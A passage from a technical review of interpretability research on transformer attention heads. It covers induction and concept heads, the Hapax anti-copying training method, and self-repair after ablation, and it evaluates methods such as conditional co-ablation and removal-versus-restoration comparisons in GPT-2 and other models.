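Trinley and colleagues conclude that a few heads carry the pronoun as part of a concept, while token copying is spread over many heads. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern well, because removing one token head changed its accuracy by 44 points. They interpret the improvements in Qwen and Llama as evidence that the two routes compete, so that removing heads that repeat the latest pronoun lets the model produce the right answer.

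The method raises doubts about what kind of heads these are because, as in Liu's experiment on Qwen, patching gives higher scores to heads whose output differs between the two runs. A head that always fetched the technician's pronoun would write "he" whichever character came first, so patching its output from one version of the story into the other would change very little, and the head would get a low score.

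A second problem with the token heads is that the technician comes second in the published example of the story used for removing them. His pronoun is therefore both correct and the most recent, so removing heads that copy the most recent pronoun shouldn't help. The example may have the two versions switched, but until someone clears this up, the evidence for competition is hard to assess.

The concept heads may not rely only on the input either. Trinley and colleagues argue that the same route carries stereotypes from training, such as the association of "technician" with "he". They modelled the answers as a mixture of three influences: the pronoun in the text, the latest pronoun and the stereotype. Leaving out the pronoun in the text usually made little difference. The errors caused by removing concept heads could therefore come from lost access to associations in the weights as well as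 from lost short-term memory.

The main results also cover each group of heads only on its own version of the task. Showing a double dissociation would require testing both groups on both versions. Feucht and colleagues' experiments are still the better evidence for two routes, one for copying exact words and one for carrying meaning.

### Training a model not to copy

Some of OLMo-2's strongest concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training. Perhaps a model has to learn to copy tokens before it can learn to use its input in more abstract ways. Researchers could test this by changing how a model is trained, but not by ablating heads after training is finished.

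Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, originally titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters without rewarding it for this kind of copying. They called the method Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves the text unchanged but ignores the model's prediction of token $x_t$ whenever the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the input:

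$$(x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{t-1}, x_t) \quad \text{for some } i < t$$

If "county muscle" appears twice, for example, the second "muscle" no longer affects training. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

The Hapax model was much worse at copying random sequences. After 5,000 training steps, it predicted the right token in 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were ignored rather than how many. By the end of training, at 19,900 steps, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. It had apparently recovered some ability to copy, even though training never directly rewarded copying.

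The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the input, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing five other countries and their capitals. Average accuracy was 19.5% for the Hapax model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. When none of the five examples had the same answer as the question, the Hapax model was more accurate, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%.

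That advantage partly comes from the test. If the task is to label a review as positive or negative and the right label never appears among the examples, every example shows the wrong one. A model that tends to copy labels will then fail, and the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. Tasks in which examples rarely share an answer are more informative. On four linguistic tasks, such as forming plurals, the Hapax model scored 39.8% and the ordinary model 30.3%. On single-word translation, they scored 6.1% and 4.3%, which is too low to conclude much about either model.

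Tasks that require picking a word out of the input mostly got worse. The ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time when asked to choose the first of three words, and the Hapax model was right 19.1% of the time. So training had made the model worse at using exact words from the input, without a comparable loss on tasks that need a new answer. This is a dissociation in only one direction, because a double dissociation would also need a training method that harms abstract tasks and spares copying.

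The Hapax model also had fewer heads that scored highly for induction. Only one scored above 0.8, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Six of the Hapax model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. Şahin and colleagues report that concept heads still developed, which is evidence against the idea that these heads need a strong token copying system to develop first. But the Hapax model never lost copying completely, so a weaker system might have been enough.

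A stricter version of the method also ignored near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space in front, and excluded 52.5% of the training tokens. Copying fell further, to 89% below the ordinary model, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks also fell, to 10.9%. The abstract tasks may depend on copying after all, or the model may simply have lost too much other training signal. A control that ignored 52.5% of tokens at random would help distinguish these explanations.

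## Why can recall survive the removal of the heads that perform it?

In Liu's number-copying test, zeroing five of Llama's heads together lowered accuracy by 20 points, but zeroing any one of them alone did not lower it. A model can keep a behaviour after losing a head for two reasons. With redundancy, several heads always do the same job, so the others still do it when one is removed. With self-repair, the contributions of other components change after the ablation and make up for part of the loss. Either way, ablating heads one at a time makes them look less important than they are.

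### Two heads that both score zero

Suppose that the model gives "muscle" a probability of 1 in 4,096 without heads A and B, and that adding 15 to its logit is enough to make it nearly certain. The table shows a purely redundant pair and a pair with perfect self-repair.

| Heads removed | Redundancy: A and B add | Surprisal in bits | Self-repair: A and B add | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
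| None | 15 and 15 | 0.000 | 15 and 0 | 0.002 |
| A | 0 and 15 | 0.002 | 0 and 15 | 0.002 |
| B | 15 and 0 | 0.002 | 15 and 0 | 0.002 |
| Both | 0 and 0 | 12 | 0 and 0 | 12 |

Each pair of heads works like a logical OR, because the model recalls the word if it still has either head, A or B. Single-head ablation therefore gives all four heads a score of about zero, even though each pair accounts for all of the recall.

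Recording logits as well as surprisal would reveal the redundant pair, since removing one head lowers the total from 30 to 15, but not the self-repairing pair, where the total stays at 15. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can measure what B adds directly to the logit before and after removing A. The researcher can also remove A and freeze B, which means pasting in B's output from the intact run. Freezing B changes nothing in the redundant pair but destroys recall in the self-repairing one.

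### Completing a name in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case of self-repair comes from a name-completion task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small prompts like the one that Li and Janson later used. For example, after an opening clause about Mary and John, the words "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The model only has to choose between two names from the input, whereas list recall requires it to reproduce a sequence. The results are good evidence about how GPT-2 small responds to ablation, but they don't identify the heads that recall a list of nouns.

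The researchers traced the answer through three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and others, which are induction heads, attend to the token after it. Both kinds pass on the position of the first "John".
2. At the end of the sentence, a group of heads picks up this signal and uses it to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name movers" (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

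The induction heads here supply a position instead of copying the next word, so we can't tell what a head does in a particular task from its usual role alone.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. When they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the margin fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads with the most direct influence on the damaged model's answer and called the top eight "backup name movers". Before the replacement, four had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had mostly copied "John".

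A circuit without these backups can still reproduce the intact model's behaviour. One such circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's margin of 3.56, while the circuit that included the backups was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. For the worst sets of heads they found, the two margins differed by up to 3.09, so even the circuit with backups left out something important.

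In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal by setting the heads' outputs to zero, and measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin. They used one sentence pattern instead of 15, which probably explains why their margin was lower in the intact model.

| | Intact | Three name movers removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name movers' direct contribution | 2.52 | 0 |
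| Eight backups' direct contribution | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads' direct contribution | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backup heads recovered 1.11 of the lost 2.52. The other 133 heads, which together opposed the right name before the ablation and supported it afterwards, recovered slightly more, 1.16. The backups therefore account for only about half of the recovery.

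Testing heads individually would have been very misleading. The drops in margin from removing each name mover alone add up to 0.30, about an eighth of what the three contribute directly. Removing only the eight backups also lowers the margin by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, nearly twice the 0.67 that their separate effects add up to. Even then, about half the margin is left and the model is right 71% of the time.

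The label "backup" also covers both redundancy and self-repair. Two of the eight backups, L9H0 and L9H7, are in layer 9 with two of the name movers, and the third name mover is in layer 10. A head receives output only from earlier layers, so removing the name movers can't change what these two backups do. The six backups in layers 10 and 11 can change their output in response, and at least some of them do. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze all eight backups, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

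That is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, presumably because other components adjusted when the backups couldn't. Freezing a different set of eight heads, which included none of the backups, caused a loss of 1.36. A list of backups for one task therefore isn't necessarily a complete list of the components that compensate.

### Where the compensation comes from

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favours networks that can work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may strengthen it in models trained that way.

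The DeepMind study ablated whole layers and used factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, so it tested memory stored in the weights. For each layer, the researchers compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit fell after ablation. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers.

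In the examples studied, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. When a middle layer was ablated, these two changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. For example, if a layer adds 3 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.9.

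McGrath and colleagues use a small example to show why the difference between the two changes matters. An early component outputs $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and a later component adds $f$:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the earlier one, and $y$ is zero with or without the ablation. If $f$ is zero when $x = u$ but becomes $u$ when $x$ is ablated, the later component is a backup, and $y$ is always $u$. Ablating $x$ has no effect in either case, but $x$ contributes to $y$ only in the backup case, so a score of zero is not evidence that a backup exists.

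Attention heads can also suppress an answer. In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression in GPT-2 small, where the head L10H7 lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Suppose earlier heads add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and L10H7 subtracts 40% of that, leaving 1.8. If an ablation removes a head that added 2, the remaining heads add 1 and L10H7 subtracts 0.4, leaving 0.6. The logit falls by 1.2 instead of 2, although no other head has replaced the one removed.

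Wang and colleagues had already identified L10H7 as one of two heads that suppress the correct name in the name task. Weaker suppression by these two heads probably accounts for much of the change in the "other 133 heads". The same could easily happen in list recall, since the next noun already occurs in the text and the model is about to predict it.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) added two more mechanisms. One is normalisation. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size $\sigma$, so the logit of token $y$ is

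$$\frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_c o_c \cdot u_y$$

where $o_c$ is the output of component $c$. Suppose the sum is 30 and $\sigma$ is 2, which gives a logit of 15. Removing a component that contributes 3 to the sum leaves 27, and the logit should be 13.5. But if the removal also shrinks $\sigma$ to 1.9, the logit is 14.2. About half of the loss has disappeared without any component changing its output.

In the other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, a small number of late MLP neurons counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

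Normalisation seems to play a small part in the name task. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its values from the intact model, the effect of the backup heads still grew about 80% as much as it did when the normalisation could change.

### Finding heads that matter only after an ablation

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed conditional co-ablation as a way to find such heads. The researcher first supplies a set $S$ of primary heads, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates every other head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once in the model without $S$, and checks whether the effect has grown:

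$$\text{score}_u = \operatorname{Var}_p(z_S - z_{S,u}) - \operatorname{Var}_p(z - z_u)$$

Here $z$ is the logits of the intact model, and subscripts show what has been ablated. $\operatorname{Var}_p$ is the variance of the change in logits over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. The method averages this variance over the prompts.

Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 80% and "John" 20%. If ablating a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1 in the intact model, the variance is 0.0016. If it lowers the logit by 1 once the name movers are gone, the variance is 0.16, and the score is about 0.158. The variance is the same whether ablation raises or lowers the logit, so a head also gets a high score if it begins to harm the answer.

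The researchers ranked the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small by this score and checked where the eight backups ranked. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method that used only the intact model. Random ranking would give 0.5. Still, only four of the top eight heads are backups, because backups make up so few of the 141.

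Conditional co-ablation also has an advantage over the method that scored 0.665, because it starts with the name movers already identified. When Gong and colleagues applied the other method before and after removing the name movers and took the difference, it scored 0.938. So nearly all of the improvement comes from comparing the model with and without the name movers.

Backup heads can also be detected in the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. Both methods use knowledge about the task but don't remove any heads.

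The test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their influence after an ablation, which is close to what the score measures. To address this, Gong and colleagues chose five likely backups using only measurements of the intact model. Conditional co-ablation ranked these even better, at 0.983. The result also depends on removing the right heads. When the researchers instead removed 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the average was 0.40.

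A second set of experiments is closer to list recall. Gong and colleagues gave eight other models random token sequences that occur twice, and took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set. Each method then chose ten more heads to remove. The table shows how much the log-probability of the repeated tokens fell after removing all 14 heads, divided by the fall when the extra ten were chosen at random.

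| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single-head ablation | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

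Conditional co-ablation beat random choice in all eight models, but it beat single-head ablation and the next ten induction heads in only five models each. Its advantage was very large in Qwen, while the methods were fairly close elsewhere.

This experiment also probably doesn't test self-repair. The ratio measures the total damage, so a head that always helped copy the sequence raises it as much as one that started helping after the ablation. The experiment does show that copying in these models depends on more than four induction heads.

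Gong and colleagues measured repair more directly in a separate test on GPT-2 small. After removing a primary set of heads, they froze each remaining head in turn and recorded how much further performance fell. They calculated the rank correlation between this loss and the conditional co-ablation score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and 0.030 for heads that detect a repeated token. The overall mean of 0.123 is reliably above zero, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201, but it is too low for the score to predict well which heads will compensate.

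### Compensation as a response that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate already push against the ablated one in the intact model, and the ablation releases that opposition without switching anything on.

The researchers tested the idea by having Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for a little over half of the verdict.

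To compare different interventions on a core neuron, they put them all on one scale. If the neuron's activation is $a$ on the current statement and $a'$ on its partner, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two, replacing the activation with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, and its average over all the data is 3.5:

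| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Average, 3.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation, which is meant to silence this neuron, more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Zero, mean and resample ablation can therefore change the signal by very different amounts, and these amounts vary between statements.

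Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right verdict at each dose. They gave $r$ the activation it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the connection between the core and $r$. If the slope is negative, $r$ is a "counterweight", whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma has a slope of −0.727 and, on true statements, an intercept of −0.332. It lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 at a dose of 0, and raises it by 0.40 at a dose of −1. The same slope and intercept give all three figures, so the neuron's effect can change from lowering the margin to raising it without any change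 in how the neuron responds to the core.

The researchers tested components they call "directions", whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Each direction is a single neuron or a similarly small part of a head or MLP. Of the 81 directions after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved with the core.

The slope is reliable, and the response is smooth but only roughly linear. The researchers fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, where the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Linear interpolation between the two nearest measured points had about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error, and a gentle curve did better still. Past −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

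This limit matters because ordinary ablations often fall outside the range. In the true-or-false task, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes of up to 5.1. The linear law covers only moderate doses, even if the paper's title may be right that every ablation is a dose. The main experiments are also limited to one task, one answer position and facts stored in the weights.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the account on GPT-2 small's name task by giving doses to two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten heads they studied in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. L11H10, the other head that works against the right name, had a curved response that became straight once they controlled L10H7 as well.

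The evidence is weaker for the backups themselves. Only four of the eight are among the seven heads that followed the law. L9H0 and L9H7 can't respond, and the slopes of L10H1 and L10H6 were too close to zero to distinguish from no response. With a different reference for the measurements, all ten heads passed. Gong and colleagues use L10H6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. This isn't yet a contradiction, because one study recorded only direct contributions and the other included effects through later layers.

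In the new account, normalisation also plays a very small role, producing at most 4.5% of the response in the cases the researchers checked. But swapping a neuron's activation for its partner's doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas zeroing a head's output can, so the figure may be too low for ordinary ablations.

### What would distinguish a switch from a standing response

The two 2026 papers agree that some heads contribute more after an ablation, but differ on what those heads are like beforehand. If the response is already present in the intact model, then weakening the name movers by a tenth should produce roughly a tenth of the compensation, and the slope near the intact state should predict the compensation after full removal. If a backup switches on instead, its contribution should stay flat until the weakening reaches some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues accept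 that a component that had almost no connection to the core in the intact model and became active only under ablation would refute their account for that case.

A low score in the intact model isn't enough to show this. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head. In their example, the primary heads supply a share $q$ of the signal and the backup supplies the remaining $1 - q$. Ablating the backup changes nothing when $q = 1$, but at $q = 0.9$ the backup already supplies 0.1, so its response to $q$ is a straight line with a slope of −1. The "dormant" head in their proof therefore has a standing connection to the primary heads, which is consistent with the rival account.

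Their experiments contain a better test. They weakened the name movers in four equal steps and measured the size of the backups' outputs relative to the intact model:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Backups' output | Random heads' output |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 1.002 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 1.003 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 1.005 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 1.006 |

The backups' output grows by almost the same amount each time, with no sign of a threshold, which favours a standing response. But the figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and the average could still look like a straight line if each head switched on at a different point. Separate curves for each head and prompt would settle the question.

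"Opposition" may be the wrong word for the backups even if their response is linear. As a group they add 0.57 to the correct answer's margin in the intact model, and they add more as the name movers weaken. L10H7 also has a negative slope, but it lowers that margin in the intact model and lacks the backups' spare copying ability.

The same experiment would work for list recall. A researcher could scale down the induction heads in small steps while GPT-2 reads the repeated nouns, and record what every other head adds to the logit of "muscle". The dose scale is harder to apply, because it relies on having two possible answers. Ahmad and colleagues point out that with more than two answers, the same ablation can be a different dose for each later component.

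## When does lost recall show that a head held the memory?

Redundancy and self-repair can make an important head look unimportant when it is ablated. Ablation can also make a head seem to hold a memory it never held, because GPT-2 may stop predicting "muscle" even though the removed head never carried that word. The ablation might have damaged the model in general, or given later layers an input unlike any in training. It might have removed a step that retrieval depends on, such as marking each noun with the one before it. The head might also have several functions, so that removing it impairs other abilities along with recall.

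Every layer computes keys and values for "muscle", so no head is the only store of the word. A head can hold the memory only in the weaker sense that it brings this particular word to the position where the model has to predict it. Showing that recall depends on the head is not enough to establish that the head does this.

### Five heads or thirty

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compared the strongest induction heads with a larger group that includes them. (This is Richard Zhe Wang, who had no part in the name-completion study by Kevin Wang and colleagues.) The larger group came from the weights alone. For each pair of heads in different layers, the study measures how well the directions that one head writes to line up with those that the other reads from:

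$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\, \lVert W \rVert}$$

Here $W$ combines the writer's value and output matrices, and $R$ is the corresponding matrix for the reader's query, key or value input. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. If $W$ and $R$ were randomly oriented, $C^2$ would average 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

Wang linked the pairs of heads that had unusually high values, and a clustering program divided most of the heads into five groups. One group of 30 heads contained the five strongest induction heads and the previous-token head L4H11, which had the strongest link to the keys of each of the five.

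The test was a block of 128 random tokens, shown twice. The "induction gain" is the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and compared each set of heads with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Gain lost | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest | Added loss on ordinary text, in nats |
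|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.09 |
| L4H11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.51 |

Removing the 25 heads outside the top five did more damage than removing the top five. L4H11 and the other 24 seem to compensate for each other, since their separate losses add up to about 15% but removing them together caused a 73% loss. One plausible reason is that several heads mark predecessors in parallel. The 25 might also include extra copying heads, and these results are compatible with either explanation. To distinguish them, a researcher could check whether the five induction heads still attend to the right token after the 25 are removed.

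In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the top five heads reduced the gain by only 4.7% and 3.6%. Removing the corresponding larger groups, with 47 and 184 heads, reduced it by 93.4% and 108.5%. The small percentages understate the damage somewhat. In GPT-2 medium, the loss on repeated tokens rose from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the right token fell from 82% to 54%. Five heads are also a smaller share of a larger model, 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but 1.3% in medium and 0.7% in large. The result is good evidence that copying in these models doesn't depend on five heads, but it isn't evidence that induction heads matter less there, because the sixth to the thirtieth strongest may also be induction heads.

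Finding the groups from weights avoids the common circularity of picking heads for their effect on a test and then reporting that effect. But Wang removed only the group that turned out to contain the induction heads. Removing each of the other four groups, which have 19 to 38 heads each, would have been a stricter comparison than removing random sets, because the heads within each group are also strongly linked to one another.

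### General damage

The gain can fall because the loss on the second block rose or because the loss on the first block fell, so both losses are needed to interpret it. In GPT-2 small, removing all 30 heads barely changed the loss on the first block, from 12.6 to 12.4 nats, but raised the loss on the second from 0.21 to 11.8, so the model had clearly stopped copying.

The result for GPT-2 large is less clear because removing the heads damaged much more than the model's memory for its input. Loss rose from 12.6 to 14.7 nats on the first block and from 0.24 to 15.8 on the second, so the repeated tokens became harder to predict than the new ones. Loss on ordinary text rose by 4.8 nats, which means the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 120.

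The gain can also hide damage. When Wang deleted the two most active dimensions of GPT-2 large's residual stream, loss rose to 15.1 nats on the first block but only to 0.46 on the second. The gain therefore grew by 19%, as though copying had improved.

Loss on random tokens is also an insensitive measure of general damage. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats, lower than the intact model's 12.6. An ablation that only spread probability more evenly across tokens could therefore lower the loss on the first block. Ordinary text is a better check, but names and phrases recur there too, so some of the 0.09-nat increase from removing the five induction heads may come from lost copying. Scoring only words that have not yet appeared in the passage would remove most of this contribution from copying.

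### Inputs unlike anything in training

Wang replaced the removed heads' outputs with their averages, which disturb later layers less than zeros do but can still disrupt the model. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing a group of 32 heads destroyed 101.3% of the gain, but removing random sets of 32 destroyed 63.5%, and random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the group destroyed 97.1%. Deleting two random directions from the residual stream destroyed between 60 and 98%. Wang attributes this to a fragile residual stream, in which one dimension accounts for 43% of the variance, and doesn't count the model as evidence. Almost any disturbance stops copying in a model like this, so a deficit is weak evidence about what the removed heads do.

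In a model that is less easily disrupted, it helps to compare different replacements for the head's output. If recall fails only when zeros replace the output, the head is probably like Gemma's L14H4, which seemed to matter for the model's general operation but not for copying. Reducing the head's output by a tenth is a further check, because the model then stays close to its normal state.

### A step that only supports retrieval

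In a further experiment by Wang, recall failed even though the words were probably still there. Wang searched GPT-2 small's residual stream for two directions that carry a lot of information about position and little about which token is present. Deleting them before every layer and at the end of the network removed 92.3% of the gain, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. Presumably the model could no longer use position to find the right token. The deletion also added 1.6 nats to the loss on ordinary text, so general damage probably contributed too.

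Previous-token heads have a similar supporting role, and a swap can distinguish them from heads that carry the word. Take two stories that differ only in one noun of the first list:

- In the original story, the first list begins "county, muscle, vapor".
- In the donor story, it begins "county, candle, vapor".

The researcher runs the model on both stories as far as the second "county", then pastes one head's output from the donor into the original. If the head carries the word, the model should now favour "candle". A previous-token head writes "preceded by county" in both stories, so pasting its output changes nothing at this point. General damage also can't explain a shift towards "candle", because there is no reason for it to favour that word over thousands of other nouns. Afendulev and colleagues applied the same logic to whole sets of stored attention vectors, and the answers followed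 the donor text.

Ablating a head during only one of the two lists also shows whether it matters for writing or for reading.

### Removing a head and restoring it

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why removal and restoration can give very different answers. Let $Y$ be the model's preference for the right word, measured as its logit minus that of a competitor. The original story is $a$, the story with an unrelated first list is $a'$, and $M$ is the output of one head. Then

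$$\text{removal effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{restoration effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

and the interaction is the first minus the second. It measures how far the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Suppose the preference for "muscle" is 10 in the original story and 0 in the other:

| Invented head | Preference after removal | Removal effect | Preference after restoration | Restoration effect | Interaction |
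|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The only previous-token head | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| The only copying head | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| One of two interchangeable copying heads | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | −8 |

Restoration misses the previous-token head, and removal underrates the interchangeable one, for the reasons given in section 1.

The name-completion task in GPT-2 small shows both errors. Nine of the model's 144 heads detect the repeated name or help pass on its position. All nine were in the top 26 when heads were ranked by removal, but only one made the top 26 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked them by restoration. In contrast, the name mover L9H9 had the largest restoration effect of any head, 2.58, but removing it lowered the preference by only 0.29. A search for the heads behind recall should therefore use both methods and treat a disagreement between them as a clue about the head's role.

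The comparison text also affects the result. The removal and restoration rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when they used three different names, so that no name repeated. With swapped names, removal would also leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, because the comparison text still has a repeated name for them to detect. For the same reason, noun lists need at least two comparison stories, one with the same nouns in a different order, which mainly tests memory for order, and one with new nouns.

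Removing a head can also do the most damage in one layer while restoring it helps most in another. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found this in a model for tables of numbers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, they report that ablating "head 2" did the most damage in layer 0, but restoring it helped most in layer 6. They describe this as one head, but heads with the same number in different layers normally have separate weights, so the result is better evidence about layers than about a single head.

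### Heads with several jobs

L5H5 is one of the five induction heads in Wang's test on random tokens. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that removing it had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads in the name task. The group of 30 also contains two of the three name movers. Removing these heads would therefore probably harm more than list recall, and measuring how much more requires running other tasks alongside the lists.

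A head's contribution may also depend on which other heads are present. In the name task, removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the preference for the right name by about 4.8, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads raise this preference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is removed. A full list of each head's functions would therefore have to include the conditions under which it performs them.

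Removing more heads doesn't always damage recall more, so the damage from removing every head is not an upper limit on the damage from removing a smaller set.

### Choosing control heads

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) proposes a check for any group of heads suspected of working together. The researcher sets the heads' outputs to zero and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. The group passes only if zeroing it raises the loss and lowers both accuracy and the correct token's logit, with a clear difference from the random sets.

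The requirement about direction is useful because neither shared activity nor a tidy attention pattern shows what a group of heads does. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, Xu found 22 heads that tended to focus their attention on the same texts. The grouping had strong statistical support, but removing the heads improved the model's predictions by 0.65 nats on the texts used to find them and by 1.25 nats on the others. Xu also reports previous-token heads that attended sharply at one stage of training even though removing them did no specific damage.

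Some of the successful cases are weaker than they look. Five heads in OLMo 1B passed on a task of continuing a repeated pattern, but the intact model got only 20 of 2,000 examples right (1%), and removing the heads lowered this to 5 (0.25%). Because the model could hardly do the task to begin with, the drop is poor evidence that these heads are responsible for it.

Removing ten heads from the first two layers of OLMo 1B raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.44 nats, 36 standard deviations above the average for random sets of heads. In the pattern task, the loss rose by 1.85 nats, but this was only 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The scores of 36 and 1.8 differ mostly because the random sets happened to give nearly identical results on ordinary text. The random sets also seem to come from the whole model, so the score of 36 doesn't rule out that removing heads from early layers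 generally does more damage.

Xu recommends the logit of the right token over the loss, but one of the study's own results is a reason to do the opposite. In Pythia 1B, removing nine heads lowered that logit by 3.0 and raised the loss by only 0.05 nats. The loss is the negative log-probability of the right token, which is

$$\log p_y = \ell_y - \log \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$$

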